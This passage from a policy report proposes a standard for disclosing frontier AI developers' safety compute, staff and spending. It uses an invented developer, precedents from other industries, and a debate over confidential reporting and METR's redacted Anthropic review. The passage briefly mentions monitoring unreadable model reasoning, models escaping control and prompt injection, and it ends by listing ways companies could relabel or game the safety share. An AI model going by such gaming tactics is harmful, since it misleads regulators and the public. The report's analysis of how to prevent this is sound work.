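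Differences in compute prices can also distort the spending figure. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company that assigned its most expensive chips to safety could report higher safety spending without doing more research. The standard should require a single company-wide average price per converted GPU-hour.

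### A draft one-page form

The form below uses the invented developer, with some details added. The first part describes the report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | The developer and all its subsidiaries |
| Period | One financial year |
| Compute that cloud partners control | Excluded; estimated at 20 units |
| Chip conversion | Hours on an H100; one GB200 counts as 2.53 |
| Changes in definitions since the last report | None |
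| Likely range for safety research compute | 3.5 to 4.5 units |
| Auditor's unresolved discrepancies | One project of 0.3 units, listed as safety research |

The second part contains the amounts. A real form would state compute in converted GPU-hours and repeat the three columns for the previous year.

| Line | Compute (units) | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
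| 1. Safety research | 4 | 400 | 0.90 |
| 2. Research for both safety and capabilities | 6 | 400 | 1.20 |
| 3. Capabilities and other research | 50 | 3,200 | 9.90 |
| **4. All research (lines 1 to 3)** | **60** | **4,000** | **12.00** |
| 5. Misuse classifiers and monitoring | 4 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 6. Security of model weights | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 7. Safety compliance | 0 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 8. Grants and donations for outside safety research | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
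| 9. Serving customers | 30 | 300 | 4.65 |
| 10. Idle compute | 6 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 11. Administration and other costs | 0 | 480 | 0.24 |
| **12. Total (lines 4 to 11)** | **100** | **5,000** | **18.58** |

A reader who defines safety narrowly can divide line 1 by line 4 and get 6.7 percent of research compute. Adding line 2 to line 1 raises the share to 16.7 percent. Mixed work is the largest source of disagreement, so the company should also have to name its biggest mixed projects.

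A broad definition of safety would include lines 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which come to $1.69 billion, or 9.1 percent of total spending. Compute accounts for $1.2 billion of that, so a standard that covered only compute would omit $490 million, or 29 percent of the company's safety investment under this definition.

The form should warn readers not to add the three columns together, because the money column already includes the compute and staff.

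### Who would bear the costs

Most of the cost would fall on developers, and it would be highest in the first year, when they would have to build the logs and agree on definitions. Nobody has published a budget for VCAD, so this estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose the invented developer needs 20 engineers at $750,000 each, 0.05 units of compute to classify jobs, and a permanent audit team costing $7.5 million a year. The total would be $30 million a year, or 0.25 percent of its research spending. This cost belongs on line 7, which would rise from $20 million to $50 million.

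An actual frontier developer could easily afford the estimated $30 million. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. At that rate, $30 million would cover about seven hours. Even if the true cost were five times the estimate, cost alone would be a weak reason to refuse.

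Researchers would also spend some time labelling their jobs. To reduce this work, the form could let companies classify very small jobs by team, since misclassifying a few would hardly change the totals. A less wealthy developer could report once a year and fill in only the second part of the form.

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees is less independent because it has a reason not to upset the developer. METR avoids this by relying on donations and refusing payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, as Chan and Huamani report. Donations might not support permanent teams at every frontier developer. A government could instead choose the auditors itself and fund them through a levy on developers, much as New York already charges large developers for the cost of its oversight. Taxpayers or the levy would also have to fund a small office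 to maintain the definitions and answer companies' questions.

### Objections from companies and researchers

Companies may say that how they divide their compute is a trade secret. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in research compute that a large training run had begun, and a random sample of projects might expose unpublished ideas. These concerns are reasonable for a report every two weeks, so the company could give the auditor current figures and publish them a few months later, with only brief descriptions of the projects. The case for keeping annual totals secret is weaker. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company has already disclosed such a split for the first half of 2026, when most of its compute bill went to research and less than a third to serving customers. On the form, Anthropic would also break down the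 research portion.

Google and Meta could object that a common form suits Anthropic better, because most of Anthropic's business is frontier AI. They would have to separate frontier AI from advertising and other products, and an arbitrary boundary could make the share they spend on safety look low. They could reasonably ask to explain the boundary on the form and keep it the same each year. Readers could then follow each company's trend with some confidence, even if comparisons between companies remained rough.

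Safety researchers worry that VCAD would count much of their best work as capabilities research, because that work may also make models more useful. Managers who wanted a higher safety share might then favour projects with no practical use. The separate line for mixed work reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because journalists would probably still quote line 1.

Some researchers would also point out, correctly, that the form measures effort and that one well-chosen experiment can be more useful than many careless ones. A government that used the safety share to rank companies by safety would therefore be misusing it. The figures are better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a company cut its safety team while its models became more capable.

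Both groups could also argue that it is too early for a standard, since VCAD itself expresses doubts about its details and AI agents are changing how research works. But waiting would not produce better definitions unless companies tried some in the meantime. A trial year could start with two or three developers filling in the form privately for the same auditor. The auditor could give them all the same 50 project descriptions to classify, then rewrite the definitions where their answers differed most.

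## Rules in other industries that require safety or compliance spending to be reported

A trial year would show where AI developers disagree about definitions, but not what happens when companies must report every year, as they do in other industries. In forms of amount disclosure, US health insurers report how much of their premiums they spend on care, California's utilities report what they did with their safety budgets, and large online platforms in the EU report how many people moderate their content. But the best evidence that a reporting rule made companies safer comes from mining, where the rule covers accidents and violations rather than spending.

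### Health insurers and the medical loss ratio

The medical loss ratio is the share of premiums that a US health insurer spends on patients' care and on improving the quality of that care. Insurers must report how they use premiums under three headings, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis and scope* (2020): clinical services, activities that improve health care quality, and all other non-claims costs. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* divides the sum of claims and quality spending by premium revenue, with an adjustment for some smaller insurers. This revenue excludes most taxes and regulatory fees.

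Insurers report to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services every year, separately for each state and line of business, according to CHIRblog, a Georgetown University health policy blog. Federal officials can audit the reports or rely on a state's audit. An insurer must pay its customers rebates if its ratio falls below 80 percent for individuals and small employers, or 85 percent for large employers.

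Claims are fairly easy to count because each one has a bill, but quality improvement needed a longer definition. The eCFR regulations exclude activities that an insurer paid for with grants, services that a doctor or hospital could bill for, and systems designed mainly to process claims. An insurer that runs a nurse-staffed phone line can count only the part of the line's work that meets the definition. AI developers would face the same problem of deciding what to count when a research team works on both safety and capabilities.

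Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums after taxes and spends $76 million on claims and $3 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 79 percent, so on that year's figures it owes small employers a $1 million rebate. If the rule didn't exclude claims systems from quality improvement, the insurer could count a $1 million system, reach 80 percent and owe no rebate.

In a 2019 paper, the economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found that after the rule was introduced, claims costs rose by about 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, while premiums did not change. Insurers had therefore raised their ratios by paying more for care. This is good evidence that the rule changed insurers' behaviour, but the rebates probably contributed more than the reports did, so we can learn little from it about the effect of disclosure alone. The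 rule also exempts employers that pay for their workers' care themselves. These employers account for almost two-thirds of covered workers, according to CHIRblog.

### Safety budgets at California's utilities

California's energy utilities must compare what they spent on safety with what the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed them to spend. The commission approves their budgets when it sets the rates they can charge. Since 2018, section 591 of the state's Public Utilities Code has required them to notify the commission every year of any money for maintenance, safety or reliability that they redirected to other purposes.

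Utilities report safety spending in an annual Risk Spending Accountability Report. The CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019) defines a programme as a set of projects or activities with a defined scope and a specific objective. For each programme, the utility reports authorised spending, actual spending, the difference between them and, where possible, units of work.

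Utilities must explain large differences in writing. For Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, a difference in operating expenses is large if it exceeds $10 million, or if it exceeds $5 million and is at least 20 percent of the authorised amount. The dollar thresholds are twice as high for capital projects. The commission's staff had suggested thresholds of 50 to 100 percent and the utilities generally wanted 30, but the commission chose the 20 percent recommended by TURN, a consumer group. Under a similar rule, the invented developer from the earlier sections would have to explain a 50 percent shortfall if it had planned to use 4 units of compute for safety but used 2.

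The CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) shows underspending that a single company-wide figure would have hidden. PG&E spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15.4 percent more than the commission had authorised, but its operating spending on gas distribution was 28 percent below the authorised amount.

Higher spending didn't always mean more work, either. PG&E spent $252.2 million on replacing worn overhead equipment, 74 percent over the authorised $144.9 million. But each unit of work cost $14,149, compared with $7,415 in the approved budget. Dividing the totals by these costs gives about 17,800 units done and 19,500 authorised, so PG&E apparently did 9 percent less work than authorised.

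The reports have also exposed a long-running shortfall at PG&E. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the commission, complained that the company had underspent by $101 million between 2020 and 2024 on a programme to replace overhead power lines before they failed. In 2024 PG&E also overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements. The office argued that neglecting the planned work had led to more emergency work. PG&E reported its spending throughout this period, so disclosure gave critics good evidence of the shortfall but did not prevent it.

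Checks on the figures are fairly weak. Commission staff review each report, and in 2025 their questions led PG&E to correct several tables. But Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) notes that the commission does not regularly audit whether utilities spent money as authorised, despite legal requirements. The commission has sometimes ordered special audits, such as the one by Crowe (2021) that compared PG&E's spending on wildfire prevention with its approved funding.

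Measuring the benefits of the spending has taken much longer. In 2014 the commission ordered a second report, comparing the expected and actual benefits of each safety programme. In 2019 it postponed setting out the details, after staff found that PG&E's risk scores had no reliable quantitative basis. It did not issue guidelines until a later decision, CPUC (2025).

### Content moderators under the EU's Digital Services Act

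Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the management of a very large platform must ensure adequate resources for managing the risks it has identified (Article 41 in the text published by the Council of the European Union, 2022). Article 42 requires the company to publish, at least every six months, the "human resources" it dedicates to content moderation for the EU, broken down by official language. The EU's code of practice for AI also requires adequate resources for managing risks, but does not require companies to publish comparable staffing figures.

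The first reports, in November 2023, were hard to compare. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) examined six companies. X reported 2,294 moderators worldwide and the same number of English speakers, and covered only 11 of the EU's 24 official languages. LinkedIn left out English. Snapchat listed staff under "language support" without saying whether they were moderators. Google warned readers not to add its numbers because some people might appear more than once.

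The European Commission responded with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which requires platforms to report moderators as full-time equivalents and to separate employees from contractors. A moderator counts towards a language only if their proficiency is at least B2 (upper intermediate). Someone who moderates in German, French and English is counted under each language but only once in the total. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in the new format in March 2026, a little over two years after the first attempt.

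Platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year, under rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The audit checks whether they comply with the DSA's duties, including the reporting duty, but the auditor would not necessarily recount every moderator.

The new reports soon showed a cut in Meta's moderation headcount for the EU, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in August, or 23 percent, according to Drecksler (2026), who writes an e-commerce newsletter. Meta said it was moving the work to AI systems. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs at both companies affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. Disclosure made the size of Meta's cut public but did not prevent it. Readers also can't tell from a headcount whether the AI systems moderate as well as the people they replaced.

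### Meta's voluntary totals

Meta has also published much larger figures that no law required. The table shows how they changed.

| Date | People | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 40,000 | More than $13 billion | Since 2016 |
| November 2023 | About 40,000 | More than $20 billion | Since 2016 |
| October 2024 | 40,000 | "More than $50 billion", currency not stated | Since 2016 |
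| 2026 | Not given | More than $30 billion | The last decade |

The 2021 figures come from Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), written before the company changed its name to Meta. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reported them while the company was facing a series of critical press stories. The figures covered safety and security in general, but Meta's *Our approach to elections* (2023) described the same number of people as working on safety and security "for global elections".

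A Meta official gave the $50 billion figure to Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca, 2024). If it was in Canadian dollars, it came to about US$36 billion. Zuckerberg had told US senators only nine months earlier that the total was more than $20 billion. Meta's latest figure (Meta, 2026) is lower than the one given in Canada, whichever currency the official meant.

Without a definition or an audit, nobody outside Meta can tell which of these figures is wrong, or whether they count different things. A running total since 2016 also can't fall, so Meta could have halved its annual spending and still announced a higher number each time. The DSA reports cover far fewer people but are much more useful because they use a fixed definition and appear every six months.

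### Environmental costs and audit fees

US securities rules require listed companies to include material estimates of capital spending on environmental control facilities when they describe the material effects of government regulations. These facilities include equipment that removes pollutants from a factory's exhaust. The estimates appear in the annual report but outside the audited accounts, and each company decides what is material.

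In a 2005 paper, the accounting researcher Dennis Patten found that companies tended to project more environmental spending than they later reported. If nobody checks a projection later, a company can use it to look responsible without spending the money. AI developers could do the same with safety budgets, so a reporting standard that allowed forecasts would need to require the actual figures afterwards.

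A direct copy of the environmental rule for AI would also miss most safety investment. The rule covers the cost of complying with regulations, but much of a developer's safety research goes beyond what any law requires. A company could, for example, report the cost of writing its safety framework and leave out the cost of its alignment team.

Audit fees are far easier to report because the auditor sends a bill, so the figures need little judgement. A listed company must disclose what it paid its outside auditor in each of the last two years, under four headings: audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. The disclosure appears in the proxy statement or annual report and is meant to help shareholders judge whether the auditor earns so much from other work that it might be reluctant to criticise the company.

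In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson used the data to report that companies paying their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of managing their earnings, though later studies disputed this. Companies then bought less of this other work from their auditors, but Congress had banned much of it in 2002, so it is hard to know how much of the decline was due to disclosure. For AI, the same rule would work best for payments to auditors. If a private firm checked a developer's compute figures, the developer could report what it paid that firm for the audit and for anything else.

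### Mine-safety records in financial reports

US mines provide the best test of whether disclosure changes safety. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains that they must also file a separate notice whenever inspectors issue an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

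All of this information was already public, because mine operators report to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't, to isolate the effect of showing investors the records. If safety improved more at mines with SEC-reporting owners after the law took effect, the new reports were a likely cause, since regulators already had the same information about both groups.

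At the mines covered by the law, citations for safety violations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that an earlier version of the study covered 151 mine owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer visits by inspectors would not explain the fall. Mines might have under-reported injuries, but they could not under-report citations, because inspectors issue them.

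Miners also produced less per hour, as one would expect if mines slowed down to work more safely. This makes it harder to argue that the companies had only changed their paperwork, and it shows that the improvement had a cost. Christensen and colleagues also found evidence in share prices and mutual funds' holdings that investors had become more aware of mine safety.

Congress passed the law about three months after the explosion at Massey Energy's mine, and the explosion itself may have made other listed owners more careful, so the result calls for some caution. Still, it is impressive for a rule that only required owners to republish existing records.

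The study supports including AI safety information in financial reports, but it does not necessarily support including spending figures. Citations record failures, so a mine owner can improve its record only by having fewer violations or persuading inspectors to overlook them, whereas a company can raise its safety spending without making anything safer. The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of serious incidents in each annual report. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so it would be in the same position as the mines in the comparison group.

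### How the rules compare

| Rule | Unit | Did the law define the categories? | Does anyone audit the figures? | What happened to behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | Share of premiums | Yes, in detail | Federal or state officials can | Spending on care rose, mainly to meet a minimum |
| Utility safety spending | Dollars and units of work | Partly | Staff review, with occasional audits | At least one shortfall lasted five years |
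| EU content moderators | Full-time equivalents | Only after the first reports | Yearly audit of compliance | Reporting improved, but Meta still cut staff |
| Meta's voluntary totals | People and dollars | No | No | No known effect |
| Environmental costs | Dollars | Broadly | No | Companies projected more than they spent |
| Audit fees | Dollars | Yes, four headings | No, but auditors' bills support them | Other services fell, but a ban also applied |
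| Mine-safety records | Citations, orders and deaths | Yes | Inspectors issue the citations | Citations and injuries fell |

Defined categories make reports more comparable, as the DSA's second attempt shows, but they do not by themselves change what companies do. Behaviour changed most clearly where a company stood to lose something, such as a rebate or investors' confidence, and where outsiders could easily recognise a bad result. If an AI developer reported a safety share of 4 percent, no penalty would yet depend on that figure, and outsiders could not easily judge it because nobody has established what a good share would be.

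### Whether the comparison with AI holds

AI developers lack settled accounting categories for safety, as did some of the other industries when reporting began. Regulators had to decide what counted as quality improvement and which language skills a moderator needed. Safety spending is harder to classify in AI because much AI research serves both safety and capabilities, whereas content moderators do little besides remove harmful posts.

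AI also has no equivalent of the insurance departments, utility commissions and mine inspectors that had supervised their industries for decades before these disclosure rules. The EU's AI Office and New York's DIGIT are both small and new. But even experienced regulators may not enforce disclosure rules well: the CPUC has regulated utilities for more than a century and does not routinely audit their safety spending.

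The difference in hazards matters more. Engineers know how power lines fail and can estimate how many miles of line a utility should replace each year, so PG&E's independent safety monitor could say that the company was replacing only about half of what it needed to. Nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment research. A regulator could see that a developer had used less safety compute than planned, but couldn't tell how much it should have used.

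There are also only 5 to 15 frontier developers, all changing quickly. Christensen and colleagues could detect an 11 percent change because they had many mines to compare, including mines the law did not affect. A similar study of AI would probably be inconclusive. Having few developers does make supervision easier, since an auditor could know each company well and follow its figures over time.

### The closest precedent

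The DSA's staffing reports are the best precedent for AI. They apply to a small number of large technology companies, some of which also develop frontier models, and the Commission enforces both the DSA's reporting rules and the AI Act. Companies had never counted this type of work in a common way before the reports began, and the Commission produced usable definitions after seeing the problems in the first reports. This weakens the argument that AI developers should not report until everyone agrees on what safety research is.

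The DSA measures moderation resources only by headcount, so a similar report from an AI developer would not reveal a cut in safety compute that left the number of safety staff unchanged. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to report their total staff, so readers can compare the number of moderators with the number of users but cannot tell what share of a platform's workforce does moderation.

Reports like those of California's utilities would help with the first problem. An AI developer could publish its planned safety compute, staff and spending for the coming year, then explain any actual figure that differed from the plan by 20 percent or more. But the CPUC approves a utility's budget before the year begins, while an AI developer would write its own plan and could avoid reporting a shortfall by planning to do very little.

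## Public disclosure or confidential reporting to regulators

Utilities and online platforms publish figures that are of little use to their competitors. An AI developer's rivals might learn more from how it divides its compute, so a rule could require developers to give some or all of the figures to a regulator or an auditor instead of publishing them.

### Four ways to divide the information

| Option | Who sees the full figures | What the public sees |
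|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | The full figures |
| Public summary | The regulator | Selected totals or shares |
| Regulator only | The regulator | Nothing, or industry-wide totals |
| Auditor only | The auditor | The auditor's opinion |

Industry-wide totals conceal each company's figure only if enough companies report. If just two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With 5 to 15 developers, working out another's figure would be much harder, but the public could not tell which developer had cut its safety compute.

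An auditor's opinion is useful only if it confirms something specific. The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections uses 4 of its 60 units of research compute for safety, or 6.7 percent. Readers would learn most of what they needed if an auditor stated that this share was above 5 percent and had not fallen since the previous year. A statement that the company's internal records were accurate would give them no information about the share.

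### What existing rules keep confidential

In the EU, officials see much more than the public does. Under Measure 7.7 of the AI Office's Code of Practice, signatories give the Office their almost unredacted Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

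Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the safeguards and the risk assessment results in general terms, but it need not cover the evaluation teams' resources. The public therefore probably wouldn't see evaluators' GPU-hours, even if a company gave them to officials in the full report.

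Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information and keep them secure, so a company has a weaker excuse for refusing to tell the AI Office how much compute it uses for safety. But if those figures count as trade secrets, the Office might be unable to publish them by company, even if it had comparable figures for every developer.

California's SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature,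 so a journalist could not obtain them by filing a request.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report confidentially to the government on their training activities, protection of model weights and safety test results. It did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers did not have to report their safety spending. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The public never saw the reports, so it had nothing to compare with later disclosures.

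The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information without publishing it. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Federal law generally keeps such material confidential, though the FTC can share it with Congress or use it in a case. Because the agency investigates unfair or deceptive practices, it could ask for a company's safety budget if the company had misled customers about it, but it ordinarily has no reason to collect the figure every year.

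### What an annual percentage would reveal

People who favour confidentiality worry that publication would help rivals and attackers and make companies less frank. People who favour publication worry that regulators lack the staff or the will to act, and they expect investors, employees and researchers to make good use of the figures. The strength of these arguments depends on how detailed the disclosures are.

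A rival would learn very little from an annual safety share. Suppose the invented developer uses 4 units of research compute for safety all year and adds a 20-unit training run that lasts two months. During the run, safety's share of research compute drops from 6.7 to 5 percent, so a rival who saw fortnightly reports could work out roughly when the run began and how large it was. Averaged over the year, the run adds only 3.3 units to research compute and lowers the share from 6.7 to 6.3 percent, which is too small a drop for a rival to tell what caused it.

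Disclosing both the amount of compute used for safety and its share of research compute reveals more than disclosing either alone. A rival who knew that 4 units made up 6.7 percent of research compute could calculate that the total was about 60 units. This would matter less to a listed company whose accounts already show its compute costs. Neither number would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards.

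Some evidence suggests that companies are franker in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which evaluators at METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

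A company may report more candidly to officials or auditors in private and give the public a more reassuring account. It has less room to do this with a percentage calculated under a fixed definition than with a written judgement, though it might still be more open in private about which projects were hard to classify.

The risk that a regulator might not want to act is a much better reason to publish the percentage a company devotes to safety than the regulator's lack of staff, since reading one percentage takes almost no staff. If the figure were confidential and an agency saw it halve and did nothing, nobody outside would know to complain. Publication would also let employees contest the figure. A safety researcher who had spent the year short of chips would have good reason to question a published share of 20 percent, but would probably never see a figure reported confidentially.

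### What a list of projects would reveal

A project-level breakdown might divide the 4 units among 50 named projects. The commercial objection is much stronger here, because a safety project can reveal something about the model it studies. METR once asked developers whether their models' architectures let them think in "neuralese", reasoning that people cannot read, instead of English. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all said no. If one of them had listed a project on monitoring such reasoning, its rivals could have guessed that it was considering a model that used it.

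A detailed list could also help attackers. If a company reported using almost no compute to defend against one type of prompt injection, attackers would know to try that type first.

Confidentiality would not guarantee frank descriptions of the projects, though. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that lawyers and communications staff reviewed companies' answers to the questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report* before METR received them, even though the companies could still redact anything before publication. METR also had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This left little room for open questions, such as how a company trained its models.

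Regulators' lack of staff is a bigger problem if developers report a list of projects rather than a percentage. If 15 companies each listed 50 projects, the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit would have 750 to examine. Outside researchers could help by challenging doubtful classifications, and they would need only a random sample of the projects, like the one in the VCAD proposal.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

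METR's November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of public reporting in which the evaluator sees the evidence and the company controls its release. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline data requests and make redactions.

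METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

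Outsiders could still check part of the argument because METR published its analysis of a benchmark index. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions. A sceptical reader can therefore dispute the size of the acceleration, although all of these estimates show some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump in capability could explain the results if only Anthropic's public models are considered, but that the unreleased models count against that explanation.

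Readers have much less evidence for assessing METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, or its view of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

The study might also have produced an independent figure for safety's share of compute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Voluntary access is a poor substitute for a legal duty here, because the company can stop the check. A regulator with legal authority could have insisted on the figure.

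Members of the UK Parliament have also been unable to see the redacted evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is sound but limited. The risk of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the report, but it justifies refusing a confidential copy only if the committee might leak it.

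### How far an auditor can stand in for the public

METR's other reviews show that an evaluator with private access can publicly disagree with a company. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

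An auditor of safety compute might similarly find that a company's largest safety project was mainly capabilities research, but whether it could say so would depend on its contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but did not use it, and redacted nothing. For the November study, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. What an auditor can report also depends on the scope of its work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out. METR also recognises that it could lose future access to companies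 if it criticises redactions.

### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra started from the premise that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to apply and has to make difficult scientific judgements. Cotra argued that other scientists should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own view.

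Cotra expects publication to help in three ways. Companies would learn about each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than companies' employees do, could take part in setting standards. And the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

This argument applies more strongly to the methods behind a safety figure than to the figure. A published share of 6.7 percent would not help a rival make its models safer, but a description of how the company monitors its AI agents might. Cotra's third benefit is the most relevant to the share, because readers who saw the definitions and a sample of projects could judge whether the auditor had been too generous.

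The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's defence of its redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

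Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to withhold some information to protect intellectual property. METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The remaining disagreement is about which information would help a rival build a more capable model. Estimates of algorithmic progress plausibly would, so Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding them, but that case does not extend to an annual figure for the share of its resources that goes to safety.

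### A tiered design

A reporting rule could give each recipient the detail it can use.

| Recipient | What it would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including investors | Safety's share of compute, staff and spending, with definitions, a likely range and the auditor's opinion | Every year |
| Regulator | The amounts behind those shares, and a list of projects | Every quarter |
| Auditor | Computing logs, samples of code and chip contracts | Permanent access |
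| Safety staff | How the company classified their own team's work | Before each annual report |
| Legislative committees | The regulator's version, in confidence | On request |

Investors would get the same figures as the public because US securities rules generally stop a listed company from privately giving material information to selected investors. Showing safety staff how the company had classified their work would take almost no effort, and they are the most likely to notice a mistake.

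Suppose the invented developer moves 2 of its 4 units of safety compute to capabilities research halfway through the year. The regulator would see the cut in the next quarterly report and could ask which tests had lost compute. The public would have to wait for the annual report. Safety would have averaged 3 units that year, so its reported share of research compute would fall from 6.7 to 5 percent, and then to 3.3 percent a year later. The rule could shorten that wait by requiring a public notice whenever the share fell by more than 25 percent.

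A company could withhold an item from the public report if it described the omission and gave a reason, much as California already requires. The auditor would state whether the omission affected its opinion. Withheld items could become public after two years unless the company showed that they were still sensitive. That would be hard to show for most research plans because the field moves so fast.

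The confidential parts would depend on the government wanting to keep collecting them, and the 2023 order lasted less than 15 months. A new government could end public reporting just as easily, but people would already have read the earlier reports.

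## How reported safety spending can be relabelled or gamed

A developer has a reason to make its safety share look high, whether it publishes the figure or sends it only to a regulator. It could lie, but it could also classify work generously, choose projects because they count as safety, or shrink the total used to calculate the share. Health insurers, Chinese manufacturers and American charities have inflated similar ratios, sometimes unintentionally.

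### Four ways to raise the share

Of the invented developer's 60 units of research compute, 4 go to safety research, 6 to work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 50 to other research. Its safety share is 6.7 percent, but it could report 10 percent in any of four ways without making its models safer.

| Method | What the company does | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Reports 6 units of safety research when its records show 4 | 6 of 60 units |
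| Relabelling | Moves 2 of the 6 mixed units to the safety line, while the same people do the same work | 6 of 60 units |
| Shifting effort | Takes 2 units from capabilities research and uses them to repeat tests that its models always pass | 6 of 60 units |
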